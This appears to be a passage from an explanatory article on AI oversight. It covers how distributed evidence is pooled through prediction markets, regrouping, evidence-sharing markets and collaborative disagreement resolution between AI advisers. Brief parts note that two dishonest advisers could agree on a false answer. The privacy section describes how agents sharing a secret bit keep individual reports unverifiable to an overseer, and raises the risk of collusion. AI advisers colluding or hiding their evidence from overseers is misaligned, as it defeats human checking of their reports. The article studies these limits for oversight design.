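An organiser who can collect only probabilities or prices can still change which events they cover. In the election example from Chen and colleagues, a market on the national result alone can stay at 50 cents. If the organiser adds a security on Iowa's result, the local expert, who knows that result, moves the security's price to $0 or $1. The analyst, who knows whether the national result will match Iowa's, can then move the national price to $0 or $1.

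Here the organiser could guess which security to add. When the organiser doesn't know who sees what, only a *complete* market is guaranteed to reveal everything. Its securities let traders express any set of probabilities over the possible states. The simplest version has one security for each state, which means 1,024 securities for ten bits and more than 2⁵⁰ for all the ways the US states could vote.

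Caring about only one question doesn't save much. Chen and colleagues prove that if the answer is yes in Y states and no in Z states, a market that works however the evidence is divided needs at least

min(Y, Z) − 1

securities, none of which traders could price from the others. For the parity of ten bits this is 511, and for 20 bits it is 524,287.

The number of securities needed falls sharply if the organiser knows how the evidence is divided. When ten agents each hold one bit, ten securities are enough, one for each bit. Chen and colleagues show that a single security is enough if the agents' pooled evidence identifies the state. They assign a different power of ten to each signal an agent might see, and the security pays the sum of the powers assigned to the signals the agents saw.

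Smaller numbers work for two coins. Suppose the security pays $1 if Alice's coin is a 1, plus $2 if Bob's is. Alice values it at $2 if she has a 1 and at $1 if she has a 0, so Bob can infer her coin from her price. He then moves the price to $0, $1, $2 or $3, and each price corresponds to one pair of coins.

Traders may find such a security strange. Chen and colleagues therefore consider an organiser who picks from a list of natural securities, but finding the smallest set that works is NP-hard, even if each security pays either $1 or nothing. The new securities also pose a practical problem for AI oversight because the organiser has to pay out on them. Someone must eventually verify the individual coins, or the organiser must find another way to reward the traders.

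### Putting the right pieces together

An organiser can change what agents see instead of what they say. For the two monitors, that means showing one monitor both the instructions and the record of actions.

The choice of pieces matters. In the intruder example, there are two accounts and four administrators, who each know about one password or key. If one administrator learns about both items for the first account and another learns about both for the second, each can say with certainty whether the intruder can get into the account they know about. The question is then whether at least one of them says yes. This is a threshold question, so ideal agents can settle it by exchanging only probabilities.

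Grouping the items by type would not be safe. Suppose the intruder has one password and one key. One administrator learns whether the intruder has each password, and another learns the same about each key. If the password and key are equally likely to belong to the same account or to different ones, whichever password or key the intruder has, both administrators report 1/2. This is the two-coin problem again, although each administrator now sees twice as much.

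For some questions, such as the parity of many fair coins, the agents' beliefs remain useless until one agent sees everything. Letting one agent see everything need not take more computation than a group would use. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for an idealised kind of language model, a single agent can simulate any group with about the same total computation by playing each member in turn.

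A single agent can be slower than a group. A group can find the parity of a long list faster by splitting it up, because the agents can work out the parity of their parts at the same time, though the number of messages then grows with the number of agents. For a question that takes several steps, such as "who is the friend of Bob's boss?", the agents have to wait for one another's answers, so splitting up the facts may save no time.

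Conversation also uses up tokens that a single agent could spend on reasoning. *PACE* (2026) estimates how many remain for each agent's turn as

(B − C) / (K × T),

where B is the total budget, C is the cost of instructions and repeated messages, K is the number of agents and T is the number of rounds. With 10,000 tokens, four agents, three rounds and overheads of 500 tokens per agent, each turn gets about 670. A single agent with the same overhead has 9,500. *PACE* cites work by Tran and Kiela (2026) in which single agents matched or beat multi-agent debate at question answering when both had equal numbers of thinking tokens.

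These results favour regrouping when one agent can read all the evidence well. In the Silo-Bench experiments, however, a single model with all the data did worse as the data grew. Regrouping is impossible if no agent is allowed to see everything, for example because the pieces belong to rival companies.

### Trading with a chat attached

Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, propose a market in which traders profit by publishing their evidence. It is meant for scientists who don't know one another and are assessing a hypothesis that may never be officially settled.

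Everyone starts with the same amount of play money and can post in a public chat. The market closes once nobody has traded for a set period. The organiser then draws the outcome at random, with the chance of "true" equal to the final price. If the price ends at 0.8, for example, contracts on "true" have an 80% chance of paying out. The organiser can later exchange the play money for real rewards.

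Suppose a hypothesis and two rival explanations are equally likely, and exactly one of the three is correct. One scientist has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second, so together they can prove the hypothesis. If they report only probabilities, each gives the hypothesis 1/2. They then move to 1 if both know that they ruled out different rivals, but stay at 1/2 if both wrongly assume that they ruled out the same one.

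In the proposed market, the price starts at 1/3. The first scientist buys at that price and posts the evidence against one rival. Other traders read it and push the price to 1/2, giving the first scientist an expected profit of 1/6 per contract. The second scientist buys at 1/2 and posts evidence against the other rival, and the price goes to 1. Because anyone can read the proof, nobody has to infer anything from the price.

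Osipov and Osipov show that this behaviour is an equilibrium if everyone expects everyone else to follow it. Their model assumes that scientists can prove what they found, that false claims persuade nobody, and that there are enough traders without private evidence to keep the price consistent with public information. They haven't tested the full system, but they cite an experiment by Almenberg, Kittlitz and Pfeiffer (2009) on a simulated genetics problem. The market failed to pool the evidence in half of the cases where traders could learn one another's evidence only from prices, but the final price was right every time the evidence was public.

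The market doesn't give Alice a reason to post her coin. Traders in the model enter only if their own evidence changes their probability, and hers leaves it at 1/2. If she posted the coin anyway, the price wouldn't move until Bob used it, and he would take the profit. Osipov and Osipov acknowledge this gap but expect such cases to be rare, for the same reason that exact false consensuses are rare. They can guarantee that the market settles the hypothesis or brings out all the evidence if each piece of evidence rules out only cases where the answer is yes or only cases where it is no. A coin doesn't meet this condition because it rules out one of each.

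Someone could still report the coin in the chat if the organiser asked for it. An organiser who suspects this kind of problem could pay for relevant facts whether or not they move the price, but someone would then have to judge which facts are relevant.

### Resolving disagreements together

A conversation can also replace the contest in AI debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask two AI advisers to work out why they disagree instead of defending fixed positions. In each round, both advisers look for the *crux*, the specific premise or step that divides them. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

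Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 cases from three sets of expert-level questions. In every case the two advisers initially disagreed and exactly one was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. "Independent advice" means the judge read arguments from two advisers who didn't interact.

| Advisers | Judge alone | Independent advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser's first answer |
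|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 | 64.9 |
| Average | 19.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 | 64.6 |

Cooperation beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, but it did not clearly beat simpler options. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judge did better with independent advice. An overseer who knew which adviser was stronger could also have done slightly better on average by using that adviser's first answer than by using either kind of discussion.

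The judge also added very little. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases on each set of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Almost all of its mistakes must therefore have come from advisers agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*. Stronger judges did a few points better with debate. The method also assumes honest advisers, since two dishonest ones could agree on a false answer.

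These experiments don't divide the evidence between the advisers, and they leave out cases where the advisers agree from the start. Alice and Bob would both start at 1/2, so their case would be left out. To help them, an overseer would have to ask what each one knows even when they give the same answer.

### When the evidence is private or too long to check

Most of these repairs reveal an agent's evidence, and the agent may object. Ramamoorthy and colleagues note that shorter messages give less away, which is another reason to keep them short. But no protocol can hide what the answer itself reveals. If Alice learns that the coins differ, she can work out Bob's coin from her own.

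An overseer who has neither coin can learn whether the coins differ without learning how either one landed. Alice and Bob first agree on a secret random bit. If it is 1, both report the opposite of what they saw, and if it is 0, both report the truth. Their reports differ exactly when the coins do, but each report by itself is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the coin was. Cryptographic methods known as *secure multi-party computation* do this for more complicated questions, but they take more messages and computing. The overseer also can no longer check individual reports against the evidence. An overseer who worries about collusion may not want AI agents to share secrets either.

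Asking first also reduces privacy, because the question reveals what the asker is interested in. A doctor's query to a medical database might reveal a patient's condition. If one agent holds the only copy of the table and must learn nothing about the query, even with unlimited computing power, it has to send the whole table. For 1,024 entries, that raises the communication from 11 bits back to 1,024. Weaker privacy guarantees, which assume that the agent's computing power is limited, can require fewer bits.

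Long evidence creates a different problem, because a message short enough to read may be hard to verify. An agent with a million bits can send their parity as a single bit, but, as in a debate, a judge would have to check every bit to be sure the parity was correct.
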